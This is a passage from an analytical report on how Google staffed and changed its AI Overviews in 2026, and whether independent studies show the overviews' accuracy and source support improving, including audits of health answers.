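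The missing duties are weaker evidence. The June posting doesn't mention training models or deciding when to withhold a summary, but it doesn't mention AI Overviews either, and the team was presumably still working on those. In their place, Google listed design reviews and documentation, which would suit almost any software engineer. Most likely someone filled in a standard list of duties and kept one line of the team's own, about measurement. The loss of the word "factual" probably means just as little, since Google had also left it out of the senior posting in December.

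The pay range rose by about 4%, but that doesn't show that the work had become more important. The June job added Mountain View, and Google wrote in December that its ranges depend partly on location. The 15% bonus target is also new, but it appears in other teams' August postings and probably comes from a change of template.

### Postings from other teams

Google was also recruiting elsewhere in Search for people to improve its AI answers. *Senior Staff Software Engineer, GenAI Quality, Search* (2026) is dated 9 March, although the job board listed it on 11 April. The engineer would earn $262,000 to $365,000 a year to improve "factuality, grounding, helpfulness, and trust" in features such as AI Overviews and AI Mode. The engineer would also decide when to use an LLM and when to rely on existing processes. That could mean showing an ordinary result instead of a written overview when a query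 has one clear answer, but Google doesn't explain which processes it means.

Google's *Senior Software Engineering Manager, Search AI Quality and Protections* (2026), dated 3 April, offers the same pay for managing more than 20 engineers in a team called Search Intelligence Trust. The team develops "safeguards, model improvements, and ranking refinements" for high-stakes queries about health, civics and finance. Its work therefore affects both what the model writes and how Search ranks pages, and the safeguards may include withholding an overview. The AI Answers Quality postings don't give a team size. The new manager may have taken over an existing group, so the figure here doesn't show that Google created 20 jobs.

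Health, finance and civics together look more like Google's established "Your Money or Your Life" topics than a response to the January news about liver tests and the startup. This posting came three months after the Guardian's report, so the two could be connected, but the errors in the January news concerned health and finance, not civics. Google also expected the manager to help Search launch new features, including Personal Intelligence, which can draw on a user's Gmail and photos.

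Google posted *Senior Software Engineer, Generative AI, Search Health* (2026) five days later. The engineer would build autoraters, write prompts and improve the "accuracy, tone, and style" of responses. The posting is weak evidence that Google was responding to the dangerous medical advice the Guardian found in AI Overviews, because the work is on AI Mode and the word "health" occurs only in the job title.

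The August postings are for a unit that Google abbreviates as SVI, which deals with specialised areas of Search. Google's *Senior Software Engineer, Search AI Quality* (2026), dated 14 August, concerns the factuality and freshness of answers about live sports, share prices, weather and travel. Unlike the ferritin answer, a football score may be correct when Search collects it and out of date a minute later. Google was blunter here than in December. It wrote of "critical quality gaps" on prominent queries and wanted the engineer to "minimize errors in AI-generated responses".

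On the same day, Google advertised for someone to improve the autoraters. According to Google's *Senior Software Engineer, Search AI Rater Quality* (2026), the aim is to shorten each round of quality work "from hours to minutes". In an eight-hour day, an engineer could try four versions of a change if each round took two hours, or 48 if each took ten minutes. Faster rounds would also make it easier to accidentally tune a system to the mistakes its autorater overlooks. Google did not say when it expected to reach this speed.

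Google's *Staff Software Engineer, Search Evaluation and Quality Team* (2026), dated 17 August, introduces the term "Evaluation-Driven Development", which means deciding how to measure a feature before building it. Google wanted to replace subjective judgments with metrics, starting with helpfulness, and to align those metrics with long-term growth in use. Growth in use is as risky a guide to accuracy as clicks, because a reader who is wrongly reassured may well come back.

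Anyone who estimates Google's hiring by counting postings will probably count some jobs twice. Google had already listed that last title on 12 July for New York alone, and added Mountain View in the August version. Google also didn't check the wording very carefully. In one of the two postings of 14 August, SVI stands for Search Verticals and Infrastructure, and in the other for Search Verticals & International. Since even a unit's name can differ between two postings on the same day, a single word added or dropped elsewhere is weak evidence of a plan.

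All three August jobs involve automated evaluation, as do the Search Health job and the senior job from December. A pattern across several postings is harder to dismiss as careless wording, and Google clearly wanted more of its quality checks to run without people. But none of the August postings mentions AI Answers Quality, so they can't show what that team was doing by then.

### What Google changed in 2026

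Product announcements are better evidence of Google's plans for Search than job postings, because they describe what Google had built or was about to release. The announcements do not link the changes they describe to AI Answers Quality.

| 2026 | Change | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| January | Gemini 3 becomes the default model for AI Overviews | Generation |
| January | Follow-up questions lead from an overview into AI Mode | Display |
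| May | Gemini 3.5 Flash becomes the default in AI Mode | Generation, in AI Mode |
| May | New labels, links and article carousels | Display |
| August | Custom layouts and interactive tools start to reach overviews | Generation and display |
| August | Some overviews expand on the results page | Display, perhaps generation |
| October | Clearer links and more context about sources | Display |
| November | Gemini 4 Hydrogen becomes the default in AI Mode and takes the hardest overview questions | Retrieval and generation |

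Google's *Just ask anything* announced on 27 January, three weeks after the first report of the hiring, that Gemini 3 was the new default for AI Overviews worldwide. Google had advertised the December jobs only 47 days earlier, so the new engineers can have had little or no part in the change. Google had also begun the change before advertising the jobs. Fortune (2025) reported in November 2025 that paying subscribers were getting Gemini 3 in AI Mode from the day of its release. According to Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews*, Google first used it in AI Overviews through a router, a program that sent only the most difficult questions to the new model.

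The router is the closest thing to a link with AI Answers Quality, the team responsible for "hard and complicated queries". Southern reported that Google gave the hardest overview questions to Gemini 4 Hydrogen in November 2026, which seems to be a similar arrangement. Someone at Google has to define which questions count as hard and test whether the new model handles them better. AI Answers Quality would be an obvious choice, but that is a guess based on the team's description.

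Hydrogen is also the clearest change to retrieval. Google called it the biggest model upgrade to Search yet, according to Newsroom America, and said Search now follows instructions more precisely and addresses each part of a question. In Sood's example, a shopper asks in one query for a laptop that is light, has a long battery life and can edit video. The system can search for these requirements separately and then write one answer. The change improves retrieval by making more use of query fan-out, a method Google already had.

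Google gave AI Mode two more models, but only for subscribers, so they don't affect ordinary overviews. *Gemini 4 Carbon Now In Google Search AI Mode* (Schwartz, 2026) reported the first on 10 November, and the second followed on 3 December, according to *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers* (Schwartz, 2026).

Most of the changes to links do not change the text of the answer. On 6 May, Google began to mark links to publications that the user subscribes to and to add further reading at the end of a response, according to WrittenlyHub's *5 New Google AI Link Features Publishers Need to Know*. Later that month, it brought Preferred Sources, the sites a user has chosen as favourites, into AI Overviews and AI Mode. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode & AI Overviews Add Preferred Sources & New Carousel* (2026) quotes Google as saying that people would be able to "easily spot"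 links to these sites. The links may be harder to spot than that, because the labels seemed to appear only when users hovered over the sources or looked at the panel of links, according to Android Central's *Google is giving a big credibility upgrade to AI overviews in Search*.

A label can help readers decide which page to open, but it doesn't correct errors in the overview. The overview on pancreatic cancer would have given equally harmful advice on fat if it had linked to a patient's favourite newspaper. Showing forum posts as links may be more useful, because readers can then see that a post comes from a stranger on Reddit. In 2024 an overview repeated a forum joke about glue as if it were Google's own answer. Google promised a carousel of perspectives from forums and social media for some searches in *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content*. In October Budaraju (2026)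 announced clearer links and more context about sources in *More ways to connect with the web from Search*. These changes also mainly affect how sources are displayed.

Longer overviews could affect accuracy more. In *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries*, Schwartz (2026) reported in late August that some overviews were expanding and pushing the ordinary results down the page. Google may only be revealing text that it used to hide behind a button, but if the model is writing more, it is also making more claims. At the rate that Xu and colleagues found, doubling the average length would raise the number of unsupported claims per overview from 1.4 to almost three, and readers would have to scroll further to reach the pages that might expose them.

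With generative UI, Google's model designs a layout for each question as well as writing the text, and it can write the code for an interactive tool. Southern (2026) reported on 19 August, in *Google Expands Generative UI Beyond AI Mode Into AI Overviews*, that the feature had started to reach overviews. Google set no date for completing the rollout. For the ferritin query, the model might build a form in which the woman enters her result. If the form used the laboratory's range, it would label her result of 20 as normal, and she might trust that more than a sentence because it seemed to be based on her own number. Engineers would then have to check the tool's code as well as the text.

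Some features that users see in Search are no better evidence of Google's plans than a job posting is. In August, people noticed AI-made illustrations in overviews, but Stein told the news site that this was "a small experiment we're no longer running", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews With AI-Generated Images In The Wild (Test Paused)*.

It is hard for outsiders to track when Google displays AI Overviews, and these announcements reveal little about it. In January Google promised Gemini 3 answers "for questions where it's helpful", but didn't explain how it decides. According to its help page, Google is gradually extending AI Overviews to more users, languages and regions. The duties in December included deciding whether to display a summary, so the team may have changed the rules during the year without announcing it.

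### A response to errors, or steady expansion?

The 2026 postings give some support to the idea that unreliable answers prompted a redesign. Google mentioned factuality, grounding, safeguards and errors in them, and offered high salaries for the work. But Google came closest to describing a redesign in the December 2025 advertisement for the overhaul of the whole Search system, and the reason it gave there was not to fix bad answers.

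The order of events fits steady expansion better than alarm over unreliable answers. Google was already moving overviews to Gemini 3 when it advertised the December jobs. It had also been testing a way to move from overviews into AI Mode since December, according to 9to5Google's *Google AI Overviews get Gemini 3 upgrade, seamless AI Mode transfer* (2026). After the glue and rock answers of 2024, Google publicly restricted when overviews appeared. In 2026 it removed overviews for two liver queries, but also made some overviews longer and added interactive tools to others. If unreliable answers had been its main concern, Google would probably have been more cautious about adding to overviews.

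Google also had commercial reasons to expand AI in Search. Sims, in *Google is remaking Search in ChatGPT's image*, describes pressure from ChatGPT and other chatbots, and writes that Google was increasing its commitment despite questions about AI Mode's reliability. Google wanted a data science manager to identify "growth and quality opportunities" for AI Overviews, according to *Staff Data Scientist Manager, Search AI Overview*, an undated posting that has since closed. The announcements don't show that Google adopted each new model to improve accuracy. PPC Land noted that Google published no technical benchmarks when it moved AI Mode to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May.

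Google's executives have been more direct about its plans than its recruiters have. Elizabeth Reid, the vice president in charge of Search, said in November that people "don't want purely AI, they want AI and the web". Schwartz (2026), in *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI*, quotes her describing a "web forward experience". If Google follows this approach, its answers will still depend on retrieved pages, and engineers who know ranking will remain useful. Google also has an interest in reassuring website owners, because it needs their pages and they fear losing visitors to its answers.

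Google's announcements show that it reworked both retrieval and answer generation in 2026 by repeatedly replacing the models and making more use of query fan-out. The postings also show that several teams were working on quality during that time, but they don't reveal a new design or show that errors reported in the news prompted the work.

Expansion can itself make fixing errors more urgent. Google's *A new era for AI Search* reported in May that AI Mode had passed one billion monthly users and that its queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch. If queries double every quarter for a year, they grow sixteenfold, and Google would have to cut its error rate by almost 94% to keep the number of wrong answers from rising. That would be reason enough to hire engineers for answer quality, even without press reports of mistakes.

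## Have AI Overviews become more accurate since?

AI Overviews answered more hard factual questions correctly in February 2026 than in October 2025, but the pages they linked to supported less of the text. This is the best available comparison over time, but it ended before anyone hired through the December postings could have changed much. Later studies give more detail about the errors, but they used different queries and grading methods, so they don't show a trend.

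### Oumi's tests in October and February

At the request of the New York Times, the AI start-up Oumi tested AI Overviews with SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers that OpenAI created to test language models. *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?*, by Mickle, Metz and colleagues, reported that overviews were accurate for 85% of 4,326 searches in October and 91% in February. The share of wrong answers fell by two-fifths, from 15% to 9%. Between the two tests, Google had moved overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

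*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) explains the study's method. A program typed each question into Google, expanded the overview, took a screenshot and converted it to text. It also collected the passages the overview linked to. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared each overview's answer with the known answer, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked whether the linked passages supported each claim.

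Oumi checked only whether an overview answered the question correctly, so an overview could count as accurate even if it contained other errors. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an overview that gave the correct age at death for Dick Drago but the wrong date of death. That overview would count as accurate if the question was about his age.

Webb's breakdown of the Gemini 3 answers covers 1,609 of the 4,326 questions, because Oumi analysed only overviews in which every link led to a specific passage it could find. Of those answers, 91% were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. A six-point gain is too large to be chance with this many questions. But if different questions dropped out in October and February, the later set may have been slightly easier.

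Oumi also compared the two models on the same questions, but it had usable overviews and links from both rounds for only 158 of them:

| | Gemini 2, late 2025 | Gemini 3, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

The press reported that the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56%, but in Webb's breakdown those figures are shares of all 158 answers. Among the correct answers alone, the share without full support rose from about 42% to 60%. The conclusion is the same, but it rests on far fewer questions than the 4,326 cited in headlines. The gain in correct answers on this small set was about eight questions and could be chance. The 14-point fall in fully supported answers is harder to attribute to chance.

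Webb suggests that the newer model may hallucinate more because it reasons at length before answering. Others have observed more hallucination in such models. A simpler possible explanation is that Gemini 3 wrote more. If each claim has an 80% chance of being supported, an overview with three claims is fully supported 51% of the time, and one with four claims only 41% of the time. One extra claim per overview could produce much of the fall even if each claim was just as likely to be supported as before.

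Oumi's check was also strict, because it used only the linked passages and the titles and addresses of the pages. Suppose an overview says that the usual ferritin range doesn't apply in pregnancy and links to the row for women in a laboratory's table. A reader who opened the page would find support in a footnote outside that row, but Oumi would mark the claim as unsupported.

### Google's objections

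Google spokesperson Ned Adriance told the Times that the study had "serious holes". According to Ortiz in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Google objected that the benchmark is full of errors, that one AI graded another, and that the questions don't resemble real searches.

SimpleQA does contain some wrong answers. Google has produced a corrected version with about a quarter of the questions, and Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by only about three percentage points. If errors in the answer key lowered the overviews' scores by three points in each round, the true figures would be 88% and 94%. The February error rate would then be 6% instead of 9%, a third lower, but the gain since October would still be six points because both rounds used the same answer key.

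Webb also points out that AI grading is standard practice, including at Google, which was advertising for engineers to build autoraters. Oumi checked its graders by hand, but on a small sample. In 25 accurate overviews, with about 75 claims at roughly three per overview, it found that HallOumi++ made no false positives and about 3% false negatives.

A later study, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), gives some support to Google's objection. It compared 100 verdicts on health answers from the public version of HallOumi with human verdicts, and 81 matched. Of the 19 that differed, 16 were statements that people judged to be supported by the source but HallOumi marked as unsupported. Oumi used a newer version, which may be better, but Oumi's figures for unsupported claims could well be too high. If HallOumi was equally strict in both rounds, that would not by itself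 create a rise between them.

Google's objection to SimpleQA's questions is stronger. Each question had to make at least one of two older OpenAI models hallucinate and have a single undisputed answer that wouldn't change over time. Few people search for facts as obscure as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, so the 9% error rate may be higher than the rate for ordinary searches. But SimpleQA also leaves out questions whose answer depends on the person asking, such as the normal range for a liver test, and overviews may do worse on those. Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that the objection was "somewhat valid" but that outside evaluations were crucial.

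Oumi and Google both have an interest in the result. Oumi sells tools for building models like the one it used as a grader, and it advertises them in its article. Google could settle much of the dispute with its own data, but David Bader, a computer scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz that the company had not published comprehensive, independently verified accuracy figures.

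Even a perfect error rate for AI Overviews would not show whether they leave people better informed. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that Oumi didn't test how often people would have found the right answer from ordinary results. Someone who opens the first link can also land on a false page or misread an accurate one.

### Why the January hiring does not explain the gain

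According to Engadget, Google had been using Gemini 3 for some overviews since November, before it advertised the December jobs. Even someone who applied on the first day and started unusually quickly would have worked there for a few weeks at most before Oumi's second test.

The new model is the obvious explanation for the gain, but Oumi's test can't separate its effect from that of other changes. Between October and February, the web changed, and Google may have changed its ranking, how it cuts snippets or its rules for showing an overview. Engineers already in AI Answers Quality may also have contributed, since someone had to test Gemini 3 and adapt it to overviews. To measure their contribution, Google would have to run the same model on the same queries with and without their changes.

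*Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) cites Google's own test data, in which Gemini 3 gave incorrect information for 28% of queries but did better with Search. The figure in Oumi's test was 9%, which suggests that retrieved pages prevent a large share of the model's mistakes. The two tests may have used different questions or versions of Gemini 3, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

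### Trending searches in March and April 2026

Xu and colleagues avoided artificial questions by using searches that were popular at the time. Every day for 40 days, their program collected trending US queries in 19 categories from Google Trends and typed them into Google. It used a new browser profile each time so earlier searches would not affect the results. It then expanded any overview and saved the text, the links and most of the linked pages.

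Overviews appeared for 13.7% of the 55,393 queries. The figure was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. It also varied by subject, from 3.5% for beauty and fashion to 46.1% for hobbies and leisure. Some queries trended for several days, and the overall figure rose to 16.0% when the researchers weighted each distinct query equally.

The researchers classed 11.0% of the 98,020 claims in these overviews as unsupported. The linked pages did not mention 7.0% of all claims, and for another 4.1% the pages conflicted with the claim or with one another. About 42% of the 7,491 overviews had no unsupported claims, while in 205 of them the pages supported fewer than half of the claims.

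Some of these claims probably had support that the program missed, because it did not read pages on social and video sites such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, which overviews often cite. Of the claims that the researchers marked as contradicted or not mentioned, 5,658 were in overviews that linked to at least one such site. If the unread pages supported all of them, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. The true figure is probably between the two, because a cited video, for example, is unlikely to confirm every fact in an overview.

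In the climate category, the pages appeared to support only 48% of claims, mostly because weather forecasts had changed by the time the program read the pages. An overview that correctly gave the afternoon's temperature could therefore fail the check that evening.

Half of the queries were about sport, and all the searches came from one location in Virginia. An unsupported claim may still be true, so the 11.0% is not an error rate. The study covered a single period, so it can't show whether overviews had improved since the previous autumn.

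The study helps answer a question raised by the postings, which is whether better retrieval would be enough. The sites cited in overviews averaged 0.73 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for sites on the first page of ordinary results. Another measure, based on links between news sites, showed no significant difference. The overviews therefore seem to have had reasonably good sources, yet about one claim in nine lacked support.

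Xu and colleagues conclude that a source's quality is largely independent of whether it supports the claim, although they don't give a figure for the correlation. If claims based on good pages are unsupported as often as claims based on poor ones, replacing every poor page with a good one would not change the share of unsupported claims. The Decoder describes a question from Oumi's test about a river near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Google found a suitable tourism site but answered with the Neuse River instead of the Little River. A more reputable website would not have helped, because Google misread the page it had found.

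Better sources can still make answers more accurate, because an Overview that faithfully summarizes a false page is still wrong. Source quality may also have some effect on how faithfully Overviews reflect their sources. The share of claims supported by their sources was highest for health, at 94.8%, and was also high for politics and science, subjects with plenty of authoritative pages.

### Tens of millions of errors an hour?

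Mickle and colleagues wrote that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. If every search had an overview and 9% of overviews were wrong, there would be about 51 million errors an hour.

But most searches probably don't have an overview. Chandler assumes that half do, which gives about 26 million errors an hour, or 616 million a day. Xu and colleagues found that 13.7% did, which would give about 7 million an hour. For Google to give even 20 million wrong answers an hour at an error rate of 9%, about 39% of searches would need an overview.

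These figures are all estimates. The 9% comes from obscure questions chosen because they had fooled an older model, while the 13.7% comes from trending searches, most of which were not phrased as questions. Multiplying the two assumes that overviews are wrong equally often for both groups. If the error rate for ordinary searches were 3%, the total would be about 2.3 million an hour.

The 13.7% may be equally far from the true share. Xu and colleagues counted each query once per run, regardless of how many people had searched for it that day. They also studied only US searches, while the five trillion is a worldwide total. Google has the data to make a better estimate, which would require a random sample of actual searches, the share of them that had an overview, and the share of those overviews that were wrong.

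Even 2 million errors an hour would be a lot. The total is also a poor measure of harm, because a wrong museum date counts as much as advice that makes a cancer patient lose weight.

### Audits of health answers

Researchers were auditing health answers before the Guardian published its cases. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined results for 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy. According to Agnoli and colleagues' summary, the vast majority of the overviews omitted basic medical safeguards. Both overviews and featured snippets relied mainly on health and wellness websites, but the snippets linked to commercial sources more often.

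Agnoli and colleagues ran a larger audit on 16–18 September 2026. They used 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, for which doctors have listed what a good answer should include and avoid. Google says it withholds overviews when it lacks confidence in them, but it showed one for 96.4% of the questions, many of which were long and described a particular patient's situation.

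OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against the doctors' lists. In an earlier check, it had agreed with doctors slightly better than the doctors agreed with one another. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness. Even for accuracy, 89% of the lost points were for missing content and 11% for errors in the text. Hebditch had objected to the same kind of omission in the liver overview.

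On a general criterion that an answer contain no factually incorrect information, 93.4% of the overviews passed, so the percentages above do not mean that 46% of the answers were false. In relevant emergency cases, the overviews referred people to care with appropriate urgency 94.9% of the time. Doctors had written many of the lists with longer chatbot answers in mind, which put short overviews at a disadvantage on completeness.

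More worryingly, some overviews contained errors that doctors had predicted. For 2,065 of the overviews, the list included a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of those overviews contained at least one such claim. One of the claims to avoid was a recommendation to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Across all the overviews, the rate was about 13%, not counting errors that nobody had listed.

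The audit also found that the linked pages often didn't support the text. After correcting for HallOumi's strictness, the researchers estimate that the linked pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had links and could be checked, with a plausible range of 45% to 69%. For example, an overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the linked pages gave that instruction. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no link. Among overviews for high-risk questions, 17.6% had no links at all, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions.

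It would be wrong to conclude from the three studies that support collapsed between spring and autumn. They measured different things:

| | February | March and April | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Obscure factual questions | Trending US searches | Health questions, often long |
| Text used to check a claim | Only the linked passages | All pages linked in the overview | Pages linked to that statement |
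| Grader | HallOumi++ | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | Public version of HallOumi |
| Unsupported | 33% of claims | 11.0% of claims | About 43% of checkable statements |

Xu and colleagues used the most generous test, since they accepted support from any linked page. Their health figure, about 5% unsupported, comes from only 74 overviews for trending queries. It is much easier to use a news article to answer a short query about a celebrity's illness than one in which a parent describes a sick child.

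Agnoli and colleagues found almost no relation between how well the links supported an overview and how accurate it was. Overviews without links were about as accurate as those with them. The researchers suggest that Gemini may write largely from what it learned in training, or that Google may choose the links after the text is written, which fits Google's documentation. A team could therefore improve the links considerably without making the medical advice any safer.

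Source quality was barely related to accuracy either. One measure of a page's credibility correlated weakly with the overview's score (0.10), and another had an even weaker negative correlation (−0.05). Unlike Xu and colleagues, the researchers found that overviews used slightly less credible sources than ordinary results, with more commercial health publishers and fewer government and academic sites. They recommend that Google hold overviews to the standards of its ordinary health rankings and turn them off for questions that are too complex or risky.

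### Gemini 4 and the missing comparison

All these tests took place before Google brought Gemini 4 to Search on 12 November 2026. Newsroom America's account of Google's announcement contains no accuracy figure. Gemini 4 Hydrogen may well make fewer mistakes, but Gemini 3 also seemed to improve accuracy while making answers harder to check.

Outsiders will find it difficult to test Hydrogen in overviews, because Google uses it there only for the hardest questions and ordinary users can't see which model wrote an answer. Early comparisons are even harder because the core update began, according to Southern, two days before the launch.

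No study has asked Google the same ordinary queries before the December postings and after new engineers had had time to work, then graded both sets of answers the same way. Oumi's test came closest, but it used unusual questions and ended in February. Agnoli and colleagues published the data and program from their September audit, so anyone could now run the same health questions with Gemini 4 in Search, grade the answers by the same lists, and compare the results with September's.

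Researchers would need to run each question several times in both periods to separate a lasting improvement from ordinary variation, because overviews change so much between runs. When Xu and colleagues compared overviews for the same query on different dates, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases and the set of links in 0.24%. Even with repeated runs, researchers could not tell whether new engineers, a new model or a change in ranking had caused an improvement.
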